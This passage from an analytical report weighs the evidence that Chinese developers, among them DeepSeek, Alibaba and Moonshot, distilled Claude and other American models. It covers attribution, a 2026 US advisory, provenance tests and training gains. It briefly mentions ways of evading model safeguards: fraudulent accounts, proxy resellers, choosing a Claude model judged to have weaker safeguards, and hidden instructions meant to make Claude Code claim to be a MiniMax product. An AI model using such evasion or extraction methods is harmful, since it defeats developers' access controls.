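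A middleman might also have been responsible. Many people reach Chinese models through outside routing services, and some resellers in the proxy market switch models without telling anyone. They normally switch to a cheaper model, which makes this explanation less likely for Opus, though not impossible if the reseller had stolen access. Anthropic could have ruled it out by sending specially marked requests directly to Moonshot and DeepSeek and looking for them in its own incoming traffic. It did not report doing this.

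### How Anthropic identified the companies

In February, Anthropic wrote that it had attributed each campaign to a specific developer with "high confidence", and it listed the main kinds of evidence. It used the same phrase in September without detailing the evidence for each company. Anthropic has not defined the phrase, which American intelligence agencies use for judgments that are based on good sources but could still be wrong.

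Network addresses can link accounts presented as unrelated, and may identify a company if someone connects from its office even once. They are much less useful when requests arrive through a proxy. An address registered to Alibaba would also be weak evidence of Alibaba's involvement, because the company rents servers to many other businesses.

Anthropic's strongest evidence appears to be request metadata, such as account details and the software that sent each request. Anthropic used it to trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and to match Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. An impostor could use a well-known researcher's name, but would have little reason to do so across a large operation meant to stay hidden. If the matches are sound, they connect employees to the accounts, but they do not show what the employees did with the replies. Anthropic did not say which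 details matched or how many people it identified.

The accounts attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent requests with coordinated timing, which is good evidence that one operator controlled them. This pattern alone cannot show whether the operator was DeepSeek or a reseller that DeepSeek used, because a reseller also pays for many accounts and spreads its customers' traffic across them.

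Anthropic compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with the company's public product plans. A close match would help distinguish MiniMax from other developers, especially if the requests matched abilities that MiniMax announced later. The switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours is less informative, because programmers often move to a new model on the day it comes out and a reseller may switch all its customers at once.

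The content of requests can show what the sender was trying to do. Tens of thousands of similar requests from hundreds of accounts suggest automation, though a business that uses Claude to write product descriptions would also send the same instructions repeatedly. Requests to write out reasoning or grade another model's answers fit distillation better, but developers also send them for the innocent purpose of comparing their own models with Claude. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are few enough that such testing could account for some of them, but it could hardly explain the 151 million attributed to Alibaba.

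Some of the September claims probably rest on a different kind of content, such as what people typed to Claude or files their programs sent it. These include Anthropic's reports that SenseTime's staff used Claude to write their distillation software, and that Zhipu's staff chose an older Claude model "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker". Such material could be very strong evidence, because it might include internal project names or the training code itself. But a mention of Qwen in someone's code would not be enough, because anyone can download Qwen's weights and developers around the world build on them.

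In some of the February cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own systems. This is useful evidence if those companies reached their conclusions independently. If they only recognized the same reseller, they confirmed that it existed but not which developer was paying it. Anthropic did not name the companies, and other American laboratories also benefit when the US government takes distillation seriously.

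Several weak clues can make a strong case if they are independent. Suppose each of two clues would appear in one in ten cases where the suspected company was innocent. If the clues are independent, both would appear in only one in a hundred such cases. If both result from how resellers work, the chance of seeing both stays close to one in ten. Shared payments and coordinated timing are related in this way, but a match with a named employee adds independent evidence.

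### What Anthropic did not publish

Anthropic is the only party known to have seen all the evidence. It published a few example requests, but it did not publish the accounts, network addresses or samples of the metadata, or say how often its methods identify the wrong company. In the same September report, its chapter on a network of deceptive dating apps listed web domains, a network address and app identifiers so that other investigators could check its work, but its chapter on distillation included nothing similar.

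Anthropic has good reasons to withhold some of this. A developer that learned which detail had exposed its staff would remove that detail next time, and account records may contain personal information about victims of card or identity theft. But Anthropic could let an independent auditor examine a sample under a confidentiality agreement. It could also explain how it divided traffic in shared networks without revealing how it detects those networks.

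How Anthropic divided the requests matters especially for Alibaba's total. Anthropic found that Alibaba had used two main groups of accounts and moved to the second after losing the first, which had nearly 5,000. Some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. This sharing doesn't distort the total if Anthropic sorted individual requests by sender, but if it assigned whole groups of accounts to their largest user, it counted other users' requests as Alibaba's. If Alibaba sent 80 percent of the requests in a group, its total for that group would be too high by a quarter.

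A lawsuit could also make evidence public, because the accused company could challenge it. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Anthropic had announced no lawsuits against the three developers when it made its first accusations. An American judgment against a company in China might be hard to enforce, so the lack of a lawsuit does not mean Anthropic doubts its case.

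### Company policy, employees and resellers

Even if Anthropic correctly links an account to an employee, that doesn't show who decided to distill Claude. A researcher might buy cheap access for ordinary programming, as many people in China do, or try a small experiment without asking a manager. A team might distill Claude with its director's approval but without the parent company's knowledge. Anthropic often writes only that "Alibaba" or "DeepSeek" did something, which hides these differences.

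The alleged acts most likely to have been company decisions are those that would have needed many people's cooperation. A single engineer could hardly send customers' requests to Claude for ten days without colleagues noticing the change in the service. Setting up a shell company, as MiniMax allegedly did, also takes money and legal work. If Anthropic's account is right, managers very probably knew about these acts.

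Even at a hypothetical price of one cent per exchange, the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba would cost $1.5 million, and someone would have had to approve the expense. If Alibaba also used the replies in three generations of Qwen, as Anthropic claims, the people in charge of training those models should have known where so much data came from. This would make the Qwen laboratory responsible, but it would not show that Alibaba's top executives knew. DeepSeek's activity in February was small enough for a few researchers to have carried out on their own, but the 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks of July are much harder to explain that way.

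A reseller that opens accounts with stolen cards commits the fraud, but a developer that knows about it and keeps buying shares the blame. SenseTime's responsibility depends on what its data vendors told it and what it asked them. It may have known that it was buying private conversations recorded without permission, or it may have accepted a vendor's assurance that the users had agreed. Anthropic did not report what SenseTime knew.

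## Evidence for the campaigns from outside Anthropic

Outsiders cannot inspect Anthropic's logs, but there is other evidence that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models. The most detailed account comes from the US government, which probably got some of it from Anthropic. OpenAI and Google have records from their own servers, though both compete with the accused companies, as Anthropic does. The most independent evidence comes from researchers who test finished Chinese models, because they need no help from an American laboratory, but it is also the hardest to interpret.

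### The advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, two days before Anthropic's third round of accusations, the NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies wrote that six Chinese developers had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok since at least late 2024. Anthropic named five of the six.

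| Developer | What the agencies allege | On Anthropic's list |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Campaigns against all four American model families, to train V3 and R1 | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | Data from GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and from Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3 | Yes |
| Alibaba | Use of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve programming, customer service and image creation | Yes |
| MiniMax | Use of Claude and Gemini in late 2025 to improve its M2 model | Yes |
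| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 | Yes |
| StepFun | Use of Claude and GPT-5 models in late 2025 and early 2026 to improve Step 4 | No |
| Xiaomi | Nothing | Yes |
| SenseTime | Nothing | Yes |

Xiaomi had the smallest total in Anthropic's September figures, so the agencies may have left it out as minor. SenseTime allegedly bought some of its Claude conversations from data vendors, which would be hard to see from network traffic. Anthropic's omission of StepFun is harder to explain, because the agencies list four Claude models among StepFun's targets. Anthropic may have missed StepFun, lacked confidence in the attribution, or reported only on later months.

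Chen and Li (2026) wrote in the Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the agencies had provided no evidence. The agencies did name specific models, skills and periods, but readers have no requests, account records or internal documents to check these claims against. The agencies' figure of "millions of exchanges" is also much vaguer than Anthropic's counts.

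The agencies wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". In American intelligence reports, "likely" normally means a probability of 55 to 80 percent. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies inferred this awareness and offered no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated the campaigns. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* describes the practice as one that Beijing tacitly encourages but does not direct. The Chinese government must have known of the accusations by April 2026, when its foreign ministry answered them, but this knowledge does not imply that it approved of the campaigns.

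Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train V3 and R1, but at least eight of them came out after DeepSeek first released V3 and R1 in December 2024 and January 2025. DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, which may explain most of the list. The updates don't explain the inclusion of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, because the agencies date the activity to between late 2024 and mid-2025.

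The list for Moonshot has similar problems. Google's image model appears twice, under its official name and its nickname, Nano Banana. The list also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that Moonshot could use without a false account. These mistakes suggest that the agencies combined lists from several sources without a careful technical check, and they make the claim about the original R1 weaker than it looks, but they do not show that the main accusation is wrong.

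### How much the agencies took from the companies

Parts of the advisory closely match what Anthropic had published in February. According to SecureWorld, the agencies also reported that MiniMax had turned to a new Claude model within 24 hours, and they cited "industry disclosures" about networks with tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. CyberScoop lists agentic reasoning, coding and data analysis, and computer vision among the abilities Moonshot wanted, in nearly the same words as Anthropic's list. Anthropic had also said it was sharing technical indicators with "relevant authorities", so the agencies may have received private data as well. The advisory probably relies on Anthropic's evidence for these points, so it should not be counted as a second confirmation.

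The agencies gave other details that do not appear in Anthropic's public accusations. They wrote that MiniMax had used hidden instructions to try to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product, and that StepFun had spread requests over a pool of employees' accounts. OpenAI, Google, a cloud provider or an intelligence source could have supplied this information. Some of the skills on DeepSeek's list have odd names, such as "functional creation optimization" and "API rule-driven tasks", that read like translations from Chinese. The agencies may have translated them from DeepSeek's own documents, which would be strong evidence from outside Anthropic, but this is a guess.

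In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China concluded that DeepSeek had very probably distilled American models unlawfully. The committee based this partly on information from OpenAI.

### OpenAI's and Google's accounts

OpenAI complained about DeepSeek more than a year before Anthropic did so publicly. In January 2025 Bloomberg reported that security researchers at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had seen people they linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API the previous fall. Microsoft and OpenAI both claimed that DeepSeek had trained R1 partly on ChatGPT, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank that wants stronger protection against Chinese theft.

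On 12 February 2026, eleven days before Anthropic's first accusation, OpenAI sent the House committee a memo with more detail. The News quotes OpenAI as having "observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees". According to FDD, OpenAI reported that these employees used outside routing services to get around its access restrictions, and that DeepSeek relied on unauthorized resellers. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI also described "new, obfuscated methods" of avoiding its defenses.

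OpenAI's evidence is the best outside support for Anthropic's claims about DeepSeek, because it came from OpenAI's own servers and was written up before Anthropic had published anything. Two companies are less likely than one to misidentify the same developer, unless a shared reseller misled both. OpenAI's evidence does not cover Claude, and some of its wording is cautious. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen Chinese model providers and university laboratories use its models in ways that would be "highly beneficial" to someone building a competitor. That shows the models' replies would have been useful for training, but not that anyone trained on them.

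Chen and Zhang cite a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun working together against Chinese distillation, so later accusations from American laboratories will be less independent of each other.

Google's threat intelligence group published its own report in February 2026, which Toner cites alongside OpenAI's memo and Anthropic's post. The report described frequent attempts by private companies and researchers around the world to extract Gemini's abilities. In one case, someone sent more than 100,000 prompts to make Gemini write out its full reasoning, apparently to reproduce it in languages other than English. Google said it noticed the attempt in real time and protected the reasoning.

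Google did not name those responsible or say they were Chinese. Mahmood, an analyst at the America First Policy Institute, nevertheless cited Google's report when he told the House committee that all major American AI companies, including Google and xAI, had accused Chinese companies of distillation. The report supports the narrower claim that outsiders try to extract reasoning from frontier models on a large scale, but it adds little to the case against any of the seven Anthropic has accused.

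### Models that name the wrong maker

Even complete server records would show only that a developer collected Claude's replies. To find out whether it trained on them, researchers look for traces in the developer's finished model.

*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of eight well-known models in January 2025. Most of the researchers worked at Chinese institutions, including Peking University, and had no obvious reason to favor Anthropic. The team asked each model who had built it, starting from 50 questions in several languages. Software then repeatedly reworded the questions to get past the model's trained answer. GPT-4o mini flagged replies that contradicted the facts, and people checked samples of its decisions.

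Under the strict rule, a reply counted only if it identified the model as another known model. DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max each gave such replies in about 25 percent of attempts. Thirty-two percent of Qwen-Max's flagged replies referred to Claude. Claude and ByteDance's Doubao produced almost no suspicious answers.

A model can give a false name for reasons other than distillation. Some of the reworded questions invited the model to play a role. When Lee and colleagues excluded questions that contained identity keywords, DeepSeek-V3's rate of false answers fell from 25 to 7 percent. Before instruction training, the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that they tested gave a false identity in 29 percent of attempts, more often than any Qwen model. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has accused Meta of covert distillation, and chatbot text on ordinary web pages is a likely explanation.

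The test can also miss real distillation. One small Qwen model gave a false identity in 21 percent of attempts before instruction training and in 0.1 percent afterward. The researchers describe Microsoft's Phi-4 as a model designed to learn from GPT, but it did not have the highest score. It usually named Microsoft as its developer, probably because Microsoft had prepared its identity data carefully, which a company that wants to hide its sources can also do.

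The Qwen-Max result is consistent with Claude's text having reached Alibaba's training data, by whatever route. But Alibaba released that version in September 2024, so the result is not evidence for or against the campaigns that Anthropic dates to 2026.

### Similar style and similar mistakes

Lee and colleagues also measured how closely models' answers resembled those of OpenAI's GPT-4o. A judge model scored each pair of answers from 1 to 5 for style, logic and content, and the researchers counted the pairs of neighboring words the answers shared.

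| Model | Developer | Judge's score | Shared word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Meta | 3.63 | 0.213 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 3.74 | 0.189 |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | 3.90 | 0.244 |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 4.05 | 0.277 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 4.10 | 0.220 |
| Qwen-Max | Alibaba | 4.17 | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o, earlier version | OpenAI | 4.24 | 0.269 |

The ranking of models by similarity to GPT-4o depends on the measure. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max are nearly as similar to GPT-4o as its own earlier version is by the judge's score, but DeepSeek-V3 is less similar than the French model Mistral Large 2 by shared word pairs. In a separate comparison on mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1 scored higher for similarity to OpenAI's o1-preview (4.68) than the finished o1 did (4.50). Since o1 is certainly more closely related to o1-preview, the score must reflect something besides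 the models' origins, perhaps that good models can solve a problem in the same way.

Copyleaks, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, used a stricter method in March 2025. Its researchers trained three classifiers to recognize the styles of Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI's models, and accepted a result only when all three agreed. On texts from those four families, the false-positive rate was 0.04 percent. The classifiers attributed 74 percent of DeepSeek-R1's texts to OpenAI. But they found no match for 99 percent of Phi-4's texts, even though Phi-4 was trained on a large amount of GPT's output. The false-positive rate also applies only to models the classifiers were trained on, which did not include R1.

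After DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, the Australian developer Sam Paech found that its word choice had become less like that of OpenAI's models and more like Gemini's. The change is more informative than a single resemblance because DeepSeek presumably trained both versions on much of the same web data. However, word choice cannot show whether any Gemini text in the training data came from DeepSeek's own requests or from someone else's dataset.

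Shared mistakes are weaker evidence of distillation than they appear, because models from different companies often make the same ones. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared hundreds of models and found that, on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, random wrong answers would match only a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. An investigator who compared a Chinese model's mistakes only with Claude's would therefore find many matches even if the two models were unrelated.

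In *Who Taught You That?* (2025), Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues tested this kind of detection on student models whose teachers they knew. Shared wording did not reliably identify the teacher. Grammatical patterns, such as two adjectives before a noun, worked better. But the researchers chose from a short list of possible teachers, while a commercial model may have learned from several teachers and billions of web pages.

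### Statistical tests of descent

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a statistical test that estimates how likely a resemblance between two models is to arise by chance. The tester only needs to be able to send requests to the models. The tester gives a model and its suspected parent the same random beginnings of text and records how often they choose the same next token, then repeats the comparison with control models unrelated to the suspected parent.

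Suppose a suspect model agrees with the parent on 460 of 1,000 prompts, and an unrelated model agrees on 400. The standard way to compare two such rates, *a*₁ and *a*₂, each measured on *n* prompts, is:

*z* = (*a*₁ − *a*₂) / √(*a*₁(1 − *a*₁)/*n* + *a*₂(1 − *a*₂)/*n*)

*z* is 0.06 divided by 0.022, or about 2.7. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 300 tests. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the gap, but the two models may have learned from the same web pages, or the control may be an unusually different model. In trials with more than 600 small models, the test found 80 to 90 percent of the true matches, and 90 to 95 percent of the matches it reported were correct. Each true match was between a parent model and a modified copy that started from its weights. A model with its own weights that was trained on some of Claude's replies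 would show a much weaker trace of Claude.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) avoids the problem of choosing controls. Developers shuffle their training examples, and a model does slightly better on the ones it was trained on later. If a suspect model also does better on the examples that came late in the original's training, it very probably descends from the original, because an unrelated model could match the random order only by luck. The test worked well on most of about 40 adapted versions of open models. But it requires the order of the training data, which Anthropic keeps secret. Anthropic could try the test itself, but there is little reason to expect a model distilled from ordinary replies to pick up that order.

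A more convincing test for the 2026 accusations would compare open-weight versions that a developer released before and after an alleged campaign. If the later version became much more like Claude in the skills that the requests covered, but not in others, web contamination would be a poor explanation. Anthropic could help by giving independent researchers a sample of the replies it believes the developer collected. A student model often predicts text from its own training data unusually well, so the researchers could check whether the later version predicts those replies better than similar ones that Claude never sent.

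### What China's government and commentators answer

China's government has mostly disputed how the accusations characterize the acts, rather than whether the acts occurred. On 9 September the commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). A spokesperson described distillation as a common, neutral technique, said that some American companies had themselves disclosed distilling many Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. The reported reply did not address false accounts, proxy services or hidden reasoning.

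The agencies had already accepted that distillation can be legitimate, so the ministry was answering an accusation they had not made. Its counterclaim would closely match the agencies' accusation only if the American companies had also broken the model owner's rules. DeepSeek, for example, expressly permits anyone to distill R1.

Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called the accusations unfounded and attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. Chan also noted that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping planned to meet later that month. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that the White House had made its April accusation shortly before a Trump visit to Beijing. Both governments therefore had diplomatic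 reasons for what they said, whether or not it was true.

Chinese commentators have mostly addressed American motives. Liu Wei, who heads a laboratory at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told Chen and Li that Washington was forcing a link between companies' technical work and the Chinese state to justify sanctions. This criticism is strongest against the agencies' claim of government awareness, for which they showed the least evidence. A commentary from Fudan University argues that Washington has used distillation to unite Congress and the administration behind a common agenda. That could be true even if every accusation is accurate. Tian Feng addressed the accusations more directly, telling Chen and Zhang that Chinese companies had advanced through lawful data sources, but he did not identify those sources in his reported comments.

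### What the companies answer

The accused companies have said little. None of the six on the agencies' list answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to Fox News when it reported Anthropic's February accusation, and Alibaba did not respond to the Global Times in June. Their silence is weak evidence of guilt, because lawyers often advise companies facing possible sanctions to say nothing.

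DeepSeek has given the most specific answer, though to the older accusation about OpenAI. In September 2025 *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1 along with its exchanges with the reviewers. DeepSeek's researchers told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They said the data for V3-Base, the model they built R1 from, came from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that they had not deliberately added synthetic text. But they acknowledged that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

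This contradicts OpenAI and the three agencies about R1. Lewis Tunstall, a reviewer from the AI company Hugging Face, told *Nature* that he could not completely rule out that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's reasoning. He thought that other groups' attempts to replicate the work showed reinforcement learning could produce such results without it. That makes DeepSeek's account believable, but reviewers could not inspect the training data, which DeepSeek has not released. Mahmood told Congress that DeepSeek had described using "external data" to improve R1, but that is not an admission, because the phrase also covers web pages and examples written by people.

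DeepSeek wrote this five months before Anthropic first accused it. The answer covers one model and its base model, and does not establish whether DeepSeek's staff later collected Claude's reasoning or passed customers' requests to Claude.

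## How much distillation contributes to Chinese models

Proof that Chinese developers had trained on Claude's replies would not show how much the replies helped. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that the rapid advances of foreign laboratories "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". It gave no measurement, and "significant part" could mean a tenth of the progress or most of it. Anthropic went further in its June letter about Alibaba, describing distillation as turning hundreds of billions of dollars of American investment into a subsidy for competitors, according to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026).

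### How much text the exchanges contain

Anthropic counts exchanges, but developers measure training data in tokens. If each exchange averages roughly 2,000 tokens, including the request and the reply, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February come to about 300 million tokens, and the 151 million it attributed to Alibaba in September come to about 300 billion.

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of chosen examples. They use another model's replies mostly during fine-tuning or shortly before it. The table compares the estimates with public fine-tuning sets, most of them listed in RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, and with the pretraining totals that DeepSeek and Alibaba have published.

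| Text | Billions of tokens |
|---|---|
| Stanford Alpaca, fine-tuning set (2023) | 0.01 |
| **Estimate:** DeepSeek's exchanges, February | 0.3 |
| Tülu 3, fine-tuning set (2024) | 0.5 |
| OpenThoughts 3, fine-tuning set (2025) | 10 |
| Olmo 3, fine-tuning set (2025) | 20 |
| **Estimate:** DeepSeek's exchanges, two weeks of July | 24 |
| **Estimate:** Alibaba's exchanges, May to July | 300 |
| DeepSeek-V3, pretraining (2024) | 14,800 |
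| Qwen3, pretraining (2025) | 36,000 |

The number of tokens per exchange could be much higher. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, his Interconnects response to Anthropic's February accusations. On that assumption, Moonshot and MiniMax together would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens by February, and Alibaba's later total would be 1.5 to 3.8 trillion. Such long exchanges are plausible for programming agents, because each new request usually repeats the whole conversation. But the repeated text gives the student model nothing new to learn from, so the higher totals overstate the amount of training material.

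DeepSeek's February exchanges are few under either assumption. Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next large model, and thought a small team had probably collected them without most of the company knowing. He thought the Moonshot and MiniMax totals were large enough to meaningfully improve a model after pretraining. The estimate for Alibaba is 15 times the size of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set but less than 1 percent of the text used to pretrain Qwen3.

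These comparisons are weak evidence because some tokens are far more useful for training than others. Zhipu allegedly used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it already had, and a request to grade an answer may return only a few scores. Lambert wrote that most distillation is this kind of processing, where a developer runs a lot of text through a model to get a small amount of good training data. Developers also throw away replies that are wrong, repetitive or too easy. But a thousand well-chosen examples can change a model's behavior a great deal.

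### Experiments on what a student gains

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned small models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Hired raters judged about 70 percent of the fine-tuned models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on standard tests, the models closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT, except on tasks that their training data covered heavily. They picked up ChatGPT's confident style but not its knowledge. Starting from a stronger base model helped more than adding imitation data.

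That study is now a poor guide to what large developers can achieve. Its models had at most 13 billion parameters and learned mostly from short answers without long reasoning traces. Its largest dataset was about 1/2,000 of the estimate for Alibaba.

DeepSeek got very different results with reasoning traces in January 2025, when it fine-tuned six open models from the Qwen and Llama families on about 800,000 samples, with R1 as the main teacher. Roughly three-quarters of the samples were worked reasoning problems. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights then solved 72.6 percent of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 percent for R1. DeepSeek also trained a Qwen model of the same size by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, without R1's samples, and it solved 47.0 percent. For a model of this size, copying a strong teacher worked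 far better than reinforcement learning and needed much less computing. DeepSeek added that surpassing the teacher may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

Less than two weeks later, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues showed in *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025) that a student model may need very few examples. They collected 59,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini, chose 1,000 for difficulty, variety and quality, and fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on them in 26 minutes.

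| Training examples | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| None (original Qwen model) | 26.7% |
| 1,000 chosen at random | 36.7% |
| 1,000 chosen with care | 50.0% |
| All 59,000 | 53.3% |

The AIME score is based on 30 problems, so the last two rows differ by one problem. Choosing the right examples mattered much more than having 59 times as many. By this standard, even 150,000 exchanges could be useful to DeepSeek. But a model can hardly learn competition mathematics from 1,000 examples. The traces more likely taught Qwen to use knowledge from its pretraining, which Alibaba did itself.

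Agent skills also transfer, as Lù and Reddy's small student showed when it learned from Gemini to operate websites.

The teacher does not have to be the strongest model available. In *OpenThoughts* (2025), Guha and colleagues compared teachers for a reasoning dataset and found that QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, even though R1 scored higher on the tests. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, reports that people who build open datasets have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller model they did not expect often works best. If that also holds inside Chinese companies, a developer that lost access to Claude could partly replace it with open-weight models, including its own.

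In September, Anthropic wrote that its own experiments showed distillation can deliver "significant uplift" in reasoning, programming and agentic tasks with fewer exchanges than the accused companies had collected. It also wrote that the gains can spread beyond the subjects the exchanges covered. It did not publish scores, the number of exchanges, the student model or the comparison model. The first finding fits the results for R1's students and s1. The second goes against what Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023, although reasoning traces may teach general habits that short answers don't. Even with full data, the experiments would show only what distillation can do for the student Anthropic chose. Qwen and Kimi may gain less because their developers already have strong models and large training sets.

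### The case for a large contribution

The NSA, CISA and FBI regard distillation as central to the development of the companies they named. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues for sanctions against the companies but acknowledges that outsiders can hardly measure how much a given campaign helped. It quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, who called distillation "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress.

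The best indirect argument that distillation helps Chinese companies is based on their shortage of computing power. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in AI computing at about nine to one. With so much less computing, Chinese companies might be expected to fall steadily behind unless they found better methods faster. Epoch AI, in *Keeping up with the GPTs*, considers it unlikely that they do, because the companies with the most computing have produced many of the most important innovations, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does. Something else must therefore help Chinese companies keep up, and distillation is an obvious candidate.

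Chinese developers benefit from the United States in several ways besides distillation. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) list some of them, including smuggled chips, training environments bought from suppliers, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models as research tools. Published American research helps too. tilmanr and Schaeffer give distillation special attention because they consider its influence "plausibly significant" and think it would be relatively easy to reduce. Being easy to reduce is a sensible reason to target distillation with policy, but it isn't evidence that distillation matters more than the other factors.

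### The case for one aid among several

Lambert does not think distillation is crucial to what Chinese laboratories achieve after pretraining. He says a developer uses a frontier model's reasoning traces mainly to start training in an area where its own model is weak, such as advanced physics problems, where American models are far ahead. The developer first trains its model on a set of good solutions, then has to generate more data, filter it and run a great deal of reinforcement learning.

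The developers' own descriptions fit this account. According to Interconnects, Zhipu fine-tuned GLM-5, then put it through three rounds of reinforcement learning, for reasoning, agentic tasks and general use. Moonshot fine-tuned Kimi K2.5, then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming, images, reasoning and agentic tasks. In reinforcement learning, the student model learns from its own attempts, so the developer has to generate them on its own chips. Claude can supply the tasks or grade the attempts, but it cannot make the attempts for the student. Lambert concludes that distillation matters less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance.

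*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly describes data from frontier models as an efficient way to start reasoning training, but far from the main driver of Chinese progress. It predicts that losing this data would not greatly harm Chinese laboratories.

Part of Lambert's argument is dated. He dismissed the use of Claude in reinforcement learning partly because the number of samples was very small. That was true of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, but Anthropic later attributed 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks to the company. His account also relies on what Chinese developers publish, and they would have little reason to disclose unauthorized use of Claude in a technical paper.

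Lambert also sees distillation as a way to get more computing, since a developer that cannot buy enough chips can pay for another company's model to generate training data. A rough calculation suggests the amount is modest. Generating a token takes about two arithmetic operations for each weight the model uses, and training on one takes about six. If Claude used 100 billion weights per token (Anthropic does not publish the number), generating all 300 billion tokens in the Alibaba estimate would take about 2 percent of the computing used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. With Lambert's longer exchanges, it would take 9 to 23 percent. The developer probably saves more by skipping many of the experiments that made the teacher model good. *Privée de puces NVIDIA, la Chine fait travailler ChatGPT et Claude* (Guyot, 2026) likewise describes distillation as cutting some costs without removing the limits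 imposed by a chip shortage.

### Why the two sides can both be right

How much distillation adds to a model depends on the developer's other training, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit. Suppose a base model scores 20 on a test and would reach 45 with training on Claude's replies alone, 50 with the developer's own training alone, and 60 with both. Distillation alone adds 25 points to the base model, which is 63 percent of the 40-point total gain. But removing it from the finished model's training would lower the score by only 10 points, or 25 percent of the gain. These numbers are invented, but people who disagree about whether distillation accounts for a "significant part" of a model's abilities can easily be using different measures. The second measure is more useful for policy, because the government can try to stop distillation but cannot take away a company's other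 training.

Dates also limit how much of Chinese models' abilities distillation can explain. Exchanges from May to July 2026 cannot have contributed to anything Qwen could do before May. The American agencies claimed that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to improve Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have affected it much. Anthropic released Fable 5 in early June and disabled it for more than two weeks that month. Earlier Claude models could still have contributed.

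People also disagree about whether a distilled model can equal its teacher. In April 2026, the White House wrote that models distilled without permission "do not replicate the full performance of the original", although they may look comparable on some benchmarks. Lebovic (2026) argues in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this is no longer always true, citing the hacking skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1. A student that beats its teacher must have learned something from its own training or from other sources, but it may still have needed the teacher to reach that level. Lambert points out that Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, which he attributes largely to good distillation within Anthropic.

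### How far behind Chinese models are

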